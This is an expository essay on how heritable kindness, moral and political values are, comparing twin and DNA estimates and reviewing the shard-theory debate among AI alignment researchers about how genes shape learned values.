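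Their other findings narrow down the reasons for the gap. Partners hardly resembled each other in personality, so assortative mating can't matter much. The genetic associations were about the same within families as among unrelated people, which means that stratification and parents' indirect influence were not inflating them. The results for education are very different. In figures from Turkheimer that Byrnes quotes, a score based on education-related variants explained 13% of the differences between unrelated people, but only 3% after researchers controlled for the parents' DNA. For height, the same control reduced the figure only from 34% to 28%.

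Michel Nivard, one of Schwaba's co-authors, suggested two other explanations in Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five personality traits*. The study may have missed extremely rare variants, and twins may rate themselves as similar for reasons unrelated to genes.

DNA studies of traits closer to morality give similarly low figures. Varun Warrier and colleagues (2018) found that common genetic variants explained about 11% of the differences in questionnaire scores for empathy among about 47,000 customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe. A 2022 meta-analysis of antisocial behavior in about 85,000 people gave about 8%. For children's behavior problems, The Infinitesimal gives estimates of 6% from common variants and 58% from twin studies.

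Evidence on political attitudes is thinner. Hatemi and colleagues, who combined the nine twin studies of ideology, also searched the genomes of about 11,000 Australians and Swedes and found no variant that met the usual standard of significance. That doesn't contradict the twin results, because a search of that size would miss thousands of tiny effects. But as with education, parents influence political attitudes directly and partners are alike, so estimates from unrelated people could be inflated for political attitudes too. Within-family data would therefore be especially valuable.

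### The missing heritability debate in 2026

In *Solving the missing heritability problem* (2019), the geneticist Alexander Young defines missing heritability as the gap between estimates from twins and estimates from DNA. The gap could exist because researchers haven't measured all the relevant variants, because genetic effects don't simply add together, or because twin studies are wrong. Young warns that more sequencing would not fix methodological problems.

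*Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the first explanation. Earlier studies had measured mostly common variants, but this one used the whole genomes of 347,630 unrelated British people and covered about 40 million variants, some carried by as few as one person in several thousand. It compared the result with an estimate from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same database, so differences between populations and questionnaires do not affect the comparison.

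Across 34 traits, genetic variants found by sequencing accounted for an average of 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives, with common variants contributing 68 percentage points and rare variants 20. For 15 of the traits, the estimates from sequencing and from relatives did not differ significantly, so sequencing seems to have captured all of their heritability.

But the estimates from relatives were themselves low, averaging about 0.34 across the 34 traits, compared with 0.49 in the twin studies collected by Polderman and colleagues. The sequencing estimates averaged 0.28. Most of the traits are physical, and none concerns kindness or values. The closest is neuroticism, with a heritability of 0.19 from sequences and 0.21 from relatives.

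Both camps therefore claimed victory, according to Scott Alexander's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate* in Astral Codex Ten. Hereditarians, who think genes explain most differences between people, pointed to the 88%, while their opponents replied that it was 88% of a modest number. Alexander thinks nothing is settled. The usual objections to twin studies apply mainly to social traits, but heritability estimates for white blood cell counts and similar measures also fall well below their twin estimates, even though people don't choose partners by white blood cell count.

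#### Gusev and the case for inflated twin estimates

In *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, published in The Infinitesimal, Gusev concludes that twin studies inflate heritability about twofold. He compares three DNA methods, one using Icelandic children and their parents, one using siblings, and one used in the British sequencing study. Each gave an average heritability of about 0.30, while twin studies of the same kinds of traits give 0.50 to 0.60.

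He rejects non-additive effects as an explanation because the sibling method would detect them and the Icelandic method would not, yet the two methods' estimates agree. Arithmetic supports this argument for interactions between pairs of variants. Siblings who share 45% of their variants share about 20% of the pairs, and siblings who share 55% share about 30%. Both differences are 10 points, so the sibling method counts these interactions in full. For a trait with an A of 0.30 and a D of 0.20, the Icelandic method would report 0.30, the sibling method 0.50 and the twin method 0.60.

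The comparison is less convincing for values, because it averages over arbitrary sets of mostly different traits. Gusev himself shows that body mass index does not fit the average. Its heritability is 0.29 to 0.34 in the Icelandic and sequencing studies, 0.39 to 0.55 in sibling studies, and 0.65 to 0.75 in twin studies. Either non-additive effects or interactions with the home would produce this ordering.

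#### Byrnes and non-additive effects in personality

Byrnes attributes the gap for height and blood pressure mainly to the limits of DNA studies, and the gap for personality and mental health mainly to non-additive effects. The sequencing study makes his explanation for physical traits harder to defend, because rare variants added only a modest amount. It has little bearing on his explanation for personality.

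In the largest sibling study so far, *Within-family heritability estimates for behavioural and disease phenotypes from 500,000 sibling pairs*, Loïc Yengo, Peter Visscher and colleagues studied 14 traits in 23andMe customers. In the preprint, they estimated heritabilities of 0.34 for having started to smoke, 0.18 for alcohol consumption and 0.48 for whether people would rather talk or listen.

That last preference is related to extraversion, for which common variants explain only 9% of the differences between people, or 13% after correction for reliability. Siblings correlated at only 0.11 on the preference. With a heritability of 0.48, they would correlate at 0.24 if the genetic effects were additive and at 0.12 if the effects came from interactions between pairs of variants. Byrnes's theory predicts this low correlation, but the evidence is weak because the heritability estimate has a standard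 error of 0.13 and may be on a different scale from the correlation, which is common for questions with only two answers.

#### Turkheimer's middle position

Turkheimer (2026), *Yengo et al on within-pair heritability*, objects that one question about talking and listening is not a measure of personality. Without it, he argues, half of the behavioral traits would show no significant heritability, and only smoking would have a significant heritability above 0.20. Birth weight, number of children, physical activity and handedness all failed the published paper's own test.

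Turkheimer concludes that the heritability of behavior is about half the old twin estimates, for reasons researchers still don't fully understand. He doesn't attribute the whole gap to unequal environments. Byrnes quotes him asking skeptics whether they believe identical twins are so alike only because their parents dressed them the same. He also warns in *Missing Heritability Revisited* against treating 0.30 as the true heritability of anything, since heritability depends on the population. He considers the prediction gap more important. Scores based on DNA predict a person's traits much less well than the same traits in their parents or siblings do.

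If Turkheimer's halving applied to adult altruism, a heritability of 0.50 would become 0.25. If Byrnes is right, the additive part would be about as low, but identical twins would still be similar mostly for genetic reasons. DNA would therefore predict someone's kindness about equally well in either case, but identical twins raised in different homes would be more alike if Byrnes is right. The sibling method could help decide between the two views on kindness, because its estimate should be close to the twin estimate if interactions between pairs of variants are responsible, and much lower if twin estimates are inflated.

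### The calls to end heritability studies

Criminologists had a similar dispute a decade earlier. Twin studies of crime typically found a heritability of about 0.50 and almost no effect of the shared environment. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Heritability Studies* (2014), Callie Burt and Ronald Simons called for an end to such studies. They argued that the twin method's assumptions fail for complex social behavior, and that a negligible effect of the shared environment is implausible because much other research shows that parenting and neighborhoods matter. They also considered it misguided to try to separate genetic from environmental influences, since the two affect each other throughout a person's development.

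J. C. Barnes, John Paul Wright and colleagues replied the same year in *Demonstrating the Validity of Twin Research in Criminology*. They wrote that the objections were 40 years old, that researchers had tested them many times, and that violating the assumptions doesn't invalidate the results.

Some of the errors bias the estimate in opposite directions. Suppose heritability is 0.30 and fraternal twins share 0.6 of the relevant genetic variation because their parents are alike. The equations would then give 0.24. If shared environment also adds 0.05 more to the correlation between identical twins than to that between fraternal twins, the estimate rises to 0.34, close to the true value. But how well the errors cancel depends on their sizes, and for traits on which partners hardly resemble each other, such as personality, little offsets an inflated estimate.

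DNA evidence since then partly supports both sides. Genetic influence on behavior appears even in comparisons between siblings, so Barnes and colleagues were right that it isn't an artifact of the twin method. But twin estimates look too high for most of the traits researchers have checked, and the errors that raise A also tend to lower C, as Burt and Simons suspected. In 2015 Burt and Simons replied that the fatal flaw was conceptual, an objection that better estimates can't resolve.

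Joseph (2026) renewed the call in *It's Time to Abandon the Classical Twin Method*. His proposal is narrower: researchers should stop comparing identical and fraternal twins, but they could still study heritability in other ways. Geneticists could do this for height or smoking, because they have DNA data from hundreds of thousands of siblings. For kindness, moral judgment and personal values, twins still provide most of the evidence, and dropping twin studies would leave a few adoption studies and DNA studies of related traits.

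## What a heritability figure leaves out

Heritability concerns only the differences between people. So even if the critics of twin studies were wrong and kindness had a heritability of 0.50 in some adult population, we could infer much less about human nature from that figure than it might seem.

### Traits that everyone shares

Genes cause people to grow two arms, yet the number of arms is barely heritable. As Byrnes explains in *Heritability*, few people have any other number, and the exceptions are mostly due to accidents. If everyone had the same DNA, the number of arms would vary almost as much as it does now.

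The philosopher Ned Block's *How Heritability Misleads about Race* (1996) distinguishes heritable traits from genetically determined ones, which genes cause to develop in any normal environment. Having five fingers is genetically determined but has low heritability. Wearing earrings was highly heritable when only women wore them, because it correlated with having two X chromosomes, even though no gene codes for earrings. Its heritability must have dropped when men started wearing them too.

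The same distinction applies to kindness. Suppose that how much a person cares about others is

caring = 10 + G + E

Here G is the person's genetic difference from the average, and E is the difference due to everything else. Both average zero, vary independently and have a variance of 1. The 10 is the same for everyone, so it adds nothing to the variance:

heritability = var(G) / (var(G) + var(E)) = 1/2 = 0.50

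If the 10 were 0, a twin study would still find a heritability of 0.50, with correlations of 0.50 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. Caring has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so with an average of 10, about 95% of people score between 7.2 and 12.8, and practically nobody is close to zero. But with an average of 0, half of the people have negative scores. If zero means indifference, these people would rather see others harmed.

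Heritability can also be zero when a trait depends heavily on genes. Block imagines a million clones of the politician Newt Gingrich, raised in very different environments. Every difference between them would be environmental, so the heritability of every trait would be zero. But the same genes would have built all their brains, and if Gingrich inherited a capacity for caring, every clone would have inherited it too.

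Natural selection may have made real people somewhat like the clones in this respect. If our ancestors needed some capacity for caring to raise their children, selection would have tended to remove genetic variants that seriously damaged it. The most important inherited part of caring could therefore differ little between people and contribute the least to its heritability.

### Genes that work through looks or treatment

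The genes behind a heritable trait may have no direct connection to it. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that despises children with red hair. Their mothers fail to feed them, other children bully them, and schools discriminate against them. If this lowered their IQ scores, the genes for red hair would look like genes for low IQ.

The same could happen with kindness. Suppose one child in ten has red hair, and mistreatment lowers these children's caring scores by 3 points. Genes have no other influence on caring, and E has a variance of 1. Hair color then adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 3² = 0.81 to the variance, so heritability is 0.81/1.81, or about 0.45. If people stopped mistreating red-haired children, heritability would fall to zero without any change in DNA.

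Real examples are probably less obvious. Block suggests that a child's attractiveness and self-confidence may affect how adults treat the child, which could explain some of the heritability of IQ. Similarly, if strangers greet attractive children warmly, those children might learn to trust people and treat them well. Some genes that affect looks would then also affect kindness. Poor health could lower a person's score on an altruism questionnaire just by leaving them less energy to volunteer.

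Johnson, Turkheimer and colleagues describe in *Beyond Heritability* how genetic effects can build up over a lifetime, as people's inherited inclinations affect their choices, and those choices affect their circumstances. Almost any behavior can therefore be heritable, including marital status and how much television people watch.

Block calls heritability a "lousy scientific concept" for this reason. As with the harshness that a difficult child provokes, the method credits the whole effect to genes, even when a difference in treatment matters just as much. Under the opposite convention, the effect of red hair would count as environmental, and many heritabilities could be much lower.

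The usual convention works well for predicting how a child will turn out, since red-haired children in Jencks's society would do worse. But someone who cites heritability as evidence that people inherit a concern for others needs to rule out indirect routes. Twin correlations can't do that, so twin studies of kindness don't show how much of its heritability comes from genes that affect sympathy itself.

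### Averages that move while heritability stays the same

Block uses an example from the geneticist Richard Lewontin to show how heritability can mislead about differences between groups. A farmer takes two handfuls of genetically varied corn from the same bag. He grows one in a uniform, rich nutrient solution and the other in a uniform, poor one. Within each group, all the differences in height are genetic, so heritability is 100%. But the second group is much shorter on average, and that difference is entirely environmental.

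Something similar happens with people. Johnson and colleagues put the heritability of height at about 90%, yet North and South Koreans, who have the same genetic background, differ in average height by six inches. Block notes that the average IQ of young Dutch men rose by 21 points between 1952 and 1982, even though IQ is substantially heritable.

Attitudes can also change quickly. Gallup's polls on same-sex marriage show how far American opinion has moved:

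| Year | Adults who thought same-sex marriage should be legal |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 27% |
| 2022 | 71% |
| 2023 | 71% |
| 2026 | 65% |

The first figure comes from Newsday, the next two from Gallup's *U.S. Same-Sex Marriage Support Holds at 71% High*, and the last from 560 The Answer's *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows*. The recent decline is mostly among Republicans. It is also uncertain, because the 2026 poll included only 1,001 adults and had a margin of error of 4 percentage points, according to Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026). The difference between two polls of that size has a margin of error of almost 6 points, about as large as the decline. The 44-point rise from 1996 to 2023 is far too large to be chance.

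If people's attitudes follow a bell curve and everyone above some cutoff supports same-sex marriage, then the cutoff was 0.61 standard deviations above the average attitude in 1996, when support was 27%. It was 0.55 below the average in 2023, when support was 71%. The average attitude therefore moved by almost 1.2 standard deviations in 27 years. Many of the adults of 1996 had died by 2023 and younger people had replaced them, but the population's DNA can't change nearly enough in one generation to explain this shift.

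If every American's attitude toward same-sex marriage had moved by the same amount between 1996 and 2023, the twin correlations, and therefore heritability, would be the same in both years. Rank-order stability would also be perfect, since everyone would keep their rank. Yet someone who viewed it more favorably than 60% of Americans in both years would have opposed it in 1996 and supported it in 2023.

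In reality, people didn't all move equally, as the decline among Republicans shows. No published twin study seems to have estimated the heritability of this attitude at both ends of the period, so the heritability may have changed. The change in opinion doesn't necessarily mean that people's basic values changed, since some may have applied an old belief in fairness to couples they had not thought about before. Still, a heritable attitude can change greatly within a lifetime, and its heritability doesn't indicate how much.

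### Heritability in other places and times

Researchers agree that heritability depends on the population. In *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna argue that it also changes in partly predictable ways as ideas and practices spread. In one of their examples, pale skin greatly increases the risk of skin cancer in a sunny country where nobody uses sunscreen, so the heritability of skin cancer should be high there. As sunscreen and hats become common, pale skin matters less and heritability should fall. They call this "masking" because a cultural practice hides the effect of a gene. Tanning salons would "unmask" the effect.

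Their best evidence concerns reading. In Australia, where children start reading lessons in kindergarten, the heritability of reading and spelling scores was 0.84 in kindergarten and 0.80 in first grade. In Sweden and Norway, where lessons start in first grade, it was 0.33 in kindergarten and 0.79 a year later. Before lessons began, Scandinavian children's scores depended largely on how much their parents had taught them. Once all the children had similar lessons, most of the remaining differences were genetic.

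If this applies to kindness, thorough moral education could make kindness more heritable. Suppose half the variance of E in the equation above comes from differences in what children learn about helping others. If every child got the same moral education, var(E) would fall from 1 to 0.5, and heritability would rise from 0.50 to 0.67. A high heritability would then partly reflect how well the society taught kindness to everyone.

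Strict norms could also lower heritability. Uchiyama and colleagues cite a large rise in the heritability of fertility in the United States in the mid-twentieth century, probably because more choices about having children became acceptable. Norms about helping might work the same way. Where people must help their neighbors or lose their reputation, those with little sympathy will help as much as anyone else, and inherited differences in sympathy will have little effect on how much people help.

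The paper appeared with 29 commentaries. One, *The evolutionary dance between culture, genes, and everything in between* (2022), agrees that measuring culture better could reveal more about how genes affect behavior. Others are critical, judging by titles such as "Changes in heritability: Unpredictable and of limited use" and "Measuring heritability: Why bother?"

The charge of unpredictability is serious because Uchiyama and colleagues offer their theory as a way to make predictions. They expect heritability to be higher on average in culturally uniform societies, but lower if a widespread practice masks genetic differences strongly enough. Researchers can therefore use the theory to predict whether heritability will rise or fall only if they already know whether a practice masks or unmasks those differences. They know this for sunscreen, but not for moral education. Most studies of schooling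 have found that education becomes more heritable as opportunities become more equal, but at least one found the opposite.

Johnson and colleagues had already argued that any particular heritability estimate means little, since estimates for personality commonly range from 20% to 50% and those for intelligence from 50% to 80%. They think twins are more useful for testing environmental causes. For example, to find out whether believing in democracy makes people vote, researchers can compare identical twins who differ in that belief. Their genes and shared upbringing can't explain any difference in how often they vote.

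In populations like those studied, heritability still helps predict how similar relatives will be in kindness. But Uchiyama and colleagues calculate that 94% of the twin pairs in the meta-analysis by Polderman and colleagues came from Western countries.

### What a small shared environment component means

The reading scores also show how easy it is to misinterpret the shared environment (C). When Scandinavian children started school, C fell by almost as much as heritability rose. Teaching still mattered as much as before, but every child now got it, so it no longer created differences between children from different homes.

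Moral teaching that reaches everyone in a country has the same effect. Suppose 4 of the 10 points in the equation come from genes that everyone has, and the other 6 from schools, laws and stories that everyone grows up with. Then C is zero, even though more than half of the average level of caring comes from what people learned.

C could look very different if researchers studied several countries together. Suppose people average 10 in one country and 8 in another, only because the second country teaches less about helping others. Within each country, the variance is 2, A is 0.50, and C is zero. Pooling equal numbers of twins from both countries adds 1 unit of variance between them. Both members of a pair grew up in the same country, so the added variance counts as shared environment. Identical twins now correlate at 2/3 and fraternal twins at 1/2, which makes A and C both 0.33.

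Twin studies within a single country don't capture differences between countries, which could matter a lot for prosocial behavior. According to Uchiyama and colleagues, Western societies score highest on prosociality toward strangers and lowest on prosociality limited to relatives. They also cite research in which cultural differences between neighboring countries were about ten times as large as genetic ones.

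Even within a country, a small C applies only to the kinds of homes that researchers studied. Byrnes notes that studies finding almost no effect of the shared environment on adults usually come from rich countries and exclude extreme poverty. Among the families in these studies, knowing that someone's adoptive parents divorced doesn't help much in predicting how anxious that person is as an adult. But these samples, like those of adoptive homes screened by agencies, can't rule out lasting harm from severe neglect.

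### Evidence on what people have in common

Twin studies can't show how much of the concern for others that people share is inherited and how much is learned, so researchers turn to other evidence. They study infants, because a concern for others that appears very early has had less time to develop through learning. But infants learn quickly, and researchers have to guess at their motives from a glance or a gesture. Behavior found in every society may be inherited, but it may also be learned. Uchiyama and colleagues point out that people have cooked for so long that their jaws and guts depend on it, yet they have no genes for making fire or cooking, and learn both from others. Helping in other species, particularly apes, suggests that some of the capacity is older than human culture. However, similar behavior in two species can have different causes, and an ape that helps a companion may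 not have anything like a moral value.

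## How genes could shape values that are learned

If people inherit some concern for others, genes must produce it by building a brain, and no newborn knows what a friend, a charity or a political party is. People learn these concepts, yet their attitudes toward them are partly heritable. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, began to disagree about how both can be true after two of them proposed a theory of where human values come from.

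### Shard theory

Quintin Pope, then a computer science doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, published shard theory in 2022. They argue that people inherit fairly simple reward circuits rather than a long list of drives, and that values are habits of choice, or "shards," that grow out of what those circuits reinforce.

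CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The sight activates the brain's reward system, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. Those thoughts then come more easily in similar situations. After enough repetitions, the person develops a lasting inclination to seek out friends and please them.

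Planning can develop in the same way. A baby who enjoys juice learns to grab a pouch, then to look around for one, and then to work out where one might be. *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (2024) retells this example and compares shard theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. It finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, in which people and animals learn to connect situations with rewards. But it also finds that the theory ignores top-down influences, which may make value learning less local in the brain.

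Pope and Turner assume that most of the brain's circuits start out mostly random and learn their content. They drew heavily on Byrnes, who proposes in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised in 2026) that more than 90% of the human brain learns from scratch, including the cortex, the brain's outer layer. In *Two subsystems*, from the same series, he uses the name Steering Subsystem for the small innate part, which includes the brainstem.

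David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) describes newborns as having hardwired reward circuits and a randomly initialized neocortex, and learning nearly everything else from experience, so it is understandable that critics thought of a blank slate.

### The argument that genes cannot reach learned concepts

*Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) argues that the built-in part must be simple. Suppose engineers want an AI that values trees. After training, its network will probably contain a concept of a tree, but nobody knows before training where it will be or what form it will take, so nobody can write a program in advance that detects it.

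Turner argues that genes can't make people fear death by specifying a circuit that fires only when someone thinks about death. People learn what death is, and the neurons that represent it probably differ from person to person, since even the general area that processes language varies. The same applies to thoughts about family, status or cheating on a partner. Genes can specify circuits that respond to signals from the senses, because the cells that carry those signals are in predictable places. Such a circuit could, for example, detect cute faces from the eye's signals and trigger a reward.

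Learned concepts may form in similar places in everyone's brain, in which case genes could wire a circuit to those places. For example, the brain might learn to detect edges in one area and shapes in another, so that the concept of a person always forms in the same position relative to them. Turner replies that the brains of people blind from birth are organized very differently. A circuit wired to the place where sighted people have the concept would connect to the wrong place in blind people, yet blind people care about others. This is good evidence that such a circuit isn't the only source of concern for others. It could still be one of several, since blind people might develop the same concern through voices and touch.

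Turner put the chance that genes can reach several interesting mental events at 4%, then raised it to 8% after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He later lowered it to 3%, partly because of a 1950s dispute about pecking in chicks. Konrad Lorenz had called pecking innate, and Daniel Lehrman answered with research that traced it to movements chicks make inside the egg. This is a weak reason to lower the figure, because if every normal chick makes those movements, genes could still control pecking indirectly.

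A later review of Turner's post describes one such route in people. Evolution produced circuits for fear and hunger long before it produced the cortex, and the cortex learns partly by predicting the body's signals. People have to learn what weapons are, but the sight of a dangerous-looking man with one then predicts a racing heart and so activates the old fear circuits, without any gene having to refer to weapons. Turner replied that he expected some of this to happen, but knew of no evidence that it gives genes meaningful access to abstract concepts.

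Pope accepts a version of the same idea, which he credits to Byrnes. Genes determine which bodily or sensory event a part of the brain learns to predict, and experience determines which thoughts predict it. If genes make sweetness rewarding and a baby learns that juice pouches contain something sweet, the thought of a pouch becomes appealing. On this view, genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent death, but they can influence how people feel about a learned concept if it reliably predicts something the body registers. This explanation works well for food and physical danger, but it's uncertain how well it extends to fairness or equality.

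### Miller's objections

In October 2022 Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who has published research in behavior genetics, criticized shard theory as a relatively blank-slate account of human values. He pointed out that even the most radical behaviorists accepted a few innate rewards, such as sweetness, so having some doesn't make a theory less of a blank slate. He argued that behavior genetics contradicts shard theory on several points:

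- Values are heritable, from food preferences to religious attitudes. For political values, he put heritability at about 40%.
- The shared environment has little effect on many of these values.
- Heritability often rises with age. If genes only set up a reward system before birth and experience did the rest, Miller would expect it to fall.
- Genes influence the structure of the whole brain, including the cortex.

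For the last point he relied on the Human Connectome Project, which uses scans to map connections in the brain, and on related studies. These studies found that genes strongly influence white matter, the fibers that connect distant regions. In one study, genes mattered more than the shared environment for the connections among 39 regions of the cortex. Another found that the way the brain shifts between patterns of connectivity over time is highly heritable. The amount of myelin, the insulation around nerve fibers, is also heritable throughout the cortex.

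Miller also cited a 2019 meta-analysis of animal behavior, which covered 476 estimates from 101 publications and found an average heritability of 0.24. Heritability was positive for every type of behavior covered, including aggression, exploration and parenting, and was as high in invertebrates as in vertebrates.

He also thought Turner's argument proved too much, because genes build spines without scanning a finished one. Variants that build a slightly better spine spread, and variants that build a brain with a useful fear of death could spread in the same way.

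### What the replies settle

Miller and Turner were partly answering different questions. Miller asked which behaviors natural selection favors, while Turner asked how a brain develops them in each generation. Another participant in the discussion compared the blink reflex with the fear of death. Babies are born with the reflex, even though they had no use for it in the womb, but they are not born fearing death or wanting dollar bills. Genes may specify the reflex directly, while a fear of death has to develop through a great deal of experience.

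Turner agreed that natural selection made people afraid when death seems likely and tends to make them care more about their own group. He denied only that genes do this by detecting the thoughts themselves. The comparison with the spine doesn't refute his claim, because a spine develops in a predictable place and a learned concept may not. But Miller is right that failing to imagine a mechanism is poor evidence that none exists.

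#### Heritable values

Pope replied that he had expected genes to explain about half the variance in any trait, including values, though he admitted that he had not studied much behavior genetics. He said shard theory is about how genes influence values and doesn't predict a particular heritability. Reward circuits can also differ between people. He thinks fox domestication shows that they differ among animals, since breeders could not otherwise have selected for tameness.

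A value can be heritable even if everyone learns it. Suppose people differ in how rewarding they find company, and this difference has a heritability of 0.80. Suppose also that it explains half of the variation in how much they come to value friendship, and that chance encounters explain the rest. The heritability of valuing friendship is then 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40.

A heritability well above zero rules out theories in which genetic differences have no influence. One commenter therefore went slightly too far in objecting that heritability can't be used to decide between nature and nurture because it is only a ratio of variances.

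Part of the disagreement is about the word "values." Byrnes complains that shard theorists use it for what he would call desires, such as liking a particular brand of chocolate, river or neighbor. Nobody thinks people have a separate gene for each of these. Twin researchers ask about much broader aims and attitudes, which genes could influence more directly.

#### Upbringing and age

Miller counted local culture as part of the shared environment (C). A commenter corrected him, pointing out that what everyone in a culture learns adds nothing to C. Even so, a small C isn't a problem for shard theory, because the theory doesn't say that the home should matter most. Children get rewards from friends, teachers and their own thoughts as well as from their parents.

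Miller's prediction that heritability would fall with age doesn't follow from the theory, so the observed rise isn't a problem for it either. Pope pointed out that the reward system operates throughout life. In reinforcement learning, rewards strengthen the behavior that preceded them. A newly initialized AI agent trained this way acts at random, and its behavior depends increasingly on the reward function as training continues. Byrnes added that innate rewards change with age, as the sex drive does at puberty.

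#### The structure of the cortex

Turner said that Miller had misread the claim that the cortex is "locally" random. Genes can determine which regions connect to which and how much insulation the fibers get, while the fine connections between individual neurons start out random. Byrnes compares this to an image-recognition network. Its designers decide which layers connect and make the network process neighboring pixels together, but the connection strengths still start out random.

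Brain scans can't test the local part of the claim, because each point in a scan averages over many thousands of neurons. The results Miller cites show that genes influence the cortex's large-scale layout, which both sides already accepted. Evidence that identical twins have matching fine connections before any relevant experience would be a real problem for shard theory. Turner said the assumption wasn't essential to his account of how people form values, but that if it were false, he would start to wonder what other complicated solutions evolution had found.

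Defenders of the random cortex also rely on a counting argument. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible letters, so it can store at most 6 billion bits. Jacob Cannell, who has argued since 2015 that the brain is mostly a general learning machine, estimates the capacity of the synapses in the cortex and cerebellum at about 10¹⁵ bits, more than 100,000 times as much. Genes therefore can't specify each synapse separately.

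This is correct, but a small genome could still produce a large amount of organized structure, just as a short program can print a million digits of pi. The limit also leaves room for many innate drives. If 1% of the genome's capacity were available for them and each took 10,000 bits, there would be room for 6,000. Both figures are invented, but the resulting estimate would have to be several hundred times too high before the genome's size limited people to a handful of drives.

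### Byrnes's account of learned but heritable values

Byrnes thinks people acquire their beliefs, goals and preferences by learning. He also thinks genes strongly influence adult personality, while parenting within the normal range has little effect on it. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), he argues that the first view leads naturally to the second, although many people consider the two incompatible.

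Byrnes's account begins with the innate reward function, the process by which a brain registers some outcomes and thoughts as good or bad. People inherit somewhat different reward functions, so one person may find company more rewarding, or risk less unpleasant, than another does. When people try a way of thinking or behaving, their reward function makes it more or less appealing, and they gradually settle into what appeals to them. In Byrnes's account, they do this without calculating their future rewards. In his example, whether Carol takes cocaine depends on whether the thought of taking it appeals to her when it comes to mind.

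People keep learning what suits them throughout life, first around their parents, then among friends, and later as adults. Moving, changing jobs and falling in love lead them to try ways of living they never saw at home, and they keep the ones that suit them. Identical twins have nearly the same reward function, so they tend to settle into similar patterns even when they live apart.

Byrnes illustrates this with a girl, Alice, whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas attractive to her. Her sheltered childhood never exposes her to these ideas, so she can't become authoritarian as a child. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, so she is much more likely to come across an argument for authoritarianism that appeals to her.

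Parents have little lasting effect in this account because they control few of the rewards. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts gets that reward at once, for exactly the right thought, perhaps 3,000 times a day. A parent offers praise a few times a day and can't see what the child is thinking. The praise may come just after some mischief that the parent missed, and the child may not even like it. (Byrnes chose these numbers for illustration.)

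#### How learning can produce rising heritability

The following model is a simplified version of Byrnes's account. Suppose an attitude is a weighted average of what a person's home taught, H, and the attitude that suits the person, S:

attitude = *w* × H + (1 − *w*) × S

H and S vary independently, each with a variance of 1. Genetic differences in reward functions account for 60% of the variation in S, and individual circumstances for the other 40%. Twins raised together have the same H, so it counts as shared environment. If the weight *w* of the home starts at 1 and falls by 10% each year, it is about 0.5 after seven years and 0.2 after fifteen.

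At a weight of 0.5, H and S each contribute 0.25 to the variance, so C is 0.50. Genes account for 60% of the remaining 0.50, so A is 0.30.

| Weight of what the home taught | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |

Heritability doubles even though the genetic differences in reward functions never change. The first two rows are close to the figures for British parents' ratings of kindness at ages 2 and 7. The match can't confirm Byrnes's account, because the same figures could appear if parents' rating habits faded, and seven-year-olds still live at home.

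#### Where the account fits the evidence

Political attitudes fit the account fairly well, since the influence of the home fades at about the age when people move out. Adoptees' near-zero resemblance to their adoptive parents in personality also fits. A review on Econlib describes a neurogeneticist's similar view that the brain's ability to change helps people counteract pressures that would otherwise alter their personalities.

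Other findings fit this account less well. The Minnesota parents still influenced their children's political attitudes after the children turned 30, and the Swedish adoptive parents influenced voting among adoptees aged about 40. Byrnes allows for exceptions, such as regional accents and some phobias, that people learn in childhood and keep. Party identification, which depends heavily on the shared home even in adults, may be another exception. If so, the account applies to only some attitudes, and Byrnes gives no rule for predicting which.

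He also cites cultural change as evidence that adults keep learning, saying that almost everyone in the United States once opposed gay marriage and almost nobody does now. Gallup polls show this is an exaggeration, and some of the change came from younger people replacing older ones, which doesn't require any adult to learn anything.

The reward function is the least developed part of this account. Byrnes says nobody yet knows what kind of innate reward would make defiant thoughts pleasant or authoritarian ideas attractive. So the account explains how a heritable attraction to authority could lead to authoritarian views, but not how genes could produce that attraction.

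#### Rival explanations

Values can be heritable even if people have the same reward function, because genes can also act through the body, as in Jencks's example of red-haired children. A commenter on Byrnes's post imagines someone genetically inclined to be small and weak, who therefore learns to fear aggressive people more.

Childhood learning could also last for life and still look genetic. One reader of *Heritability* recalls being very frightened by a story that older neighborhood children invented about a kidnapper. The reader still had some anxiety as an adult that seemed to come from the story, while other children probably soon forgot it. If genes determine how strongly children react to experiences that most of them have, identical twins will both stay anxious or both forget. Heritability would be high and C low, as in Byrnes's account, but without any drift in adulthood.

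The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when adults' circumstances change. If Byrnes is right, people who move to a very different place should gradually adopt whatever suits them there, but if early reactions last, people who move should change much less. Researchers could test this by following identical and fraternal twins before and after one twin emigrates or changes profession. A further possibility is that people keep learning but never find what would suit them best, because a lifetime is too short to try enough ways of living.

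### Few simple drives or many specialized ones

Studies of twins and adoptees provide strong evidence that genes contribute to differences in political and religious attitudes. This rules out a "blank slate" in the sense that genes have no effect on those differences, but Pope and Turner never defended that view. Heritable values, a weak lasting influence of the home and a heritable brain layout are all compatible with people being born with either five crude rewards or five hundred specialized drives.

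Twin data could help a little if researchers measured many values at once. Suppose that all heritable differences in 20 values came from three drives whose effects simply added up. Three genetic factors would then explain all the genetic correlations among the values. If researchers needed 15 factors, three such drives could not account for all the heritable differences. But the additional factors might reflect height, health or general learning ability. The method would also miss any drive that is equally strong in everyone, because it detects only differences between people.

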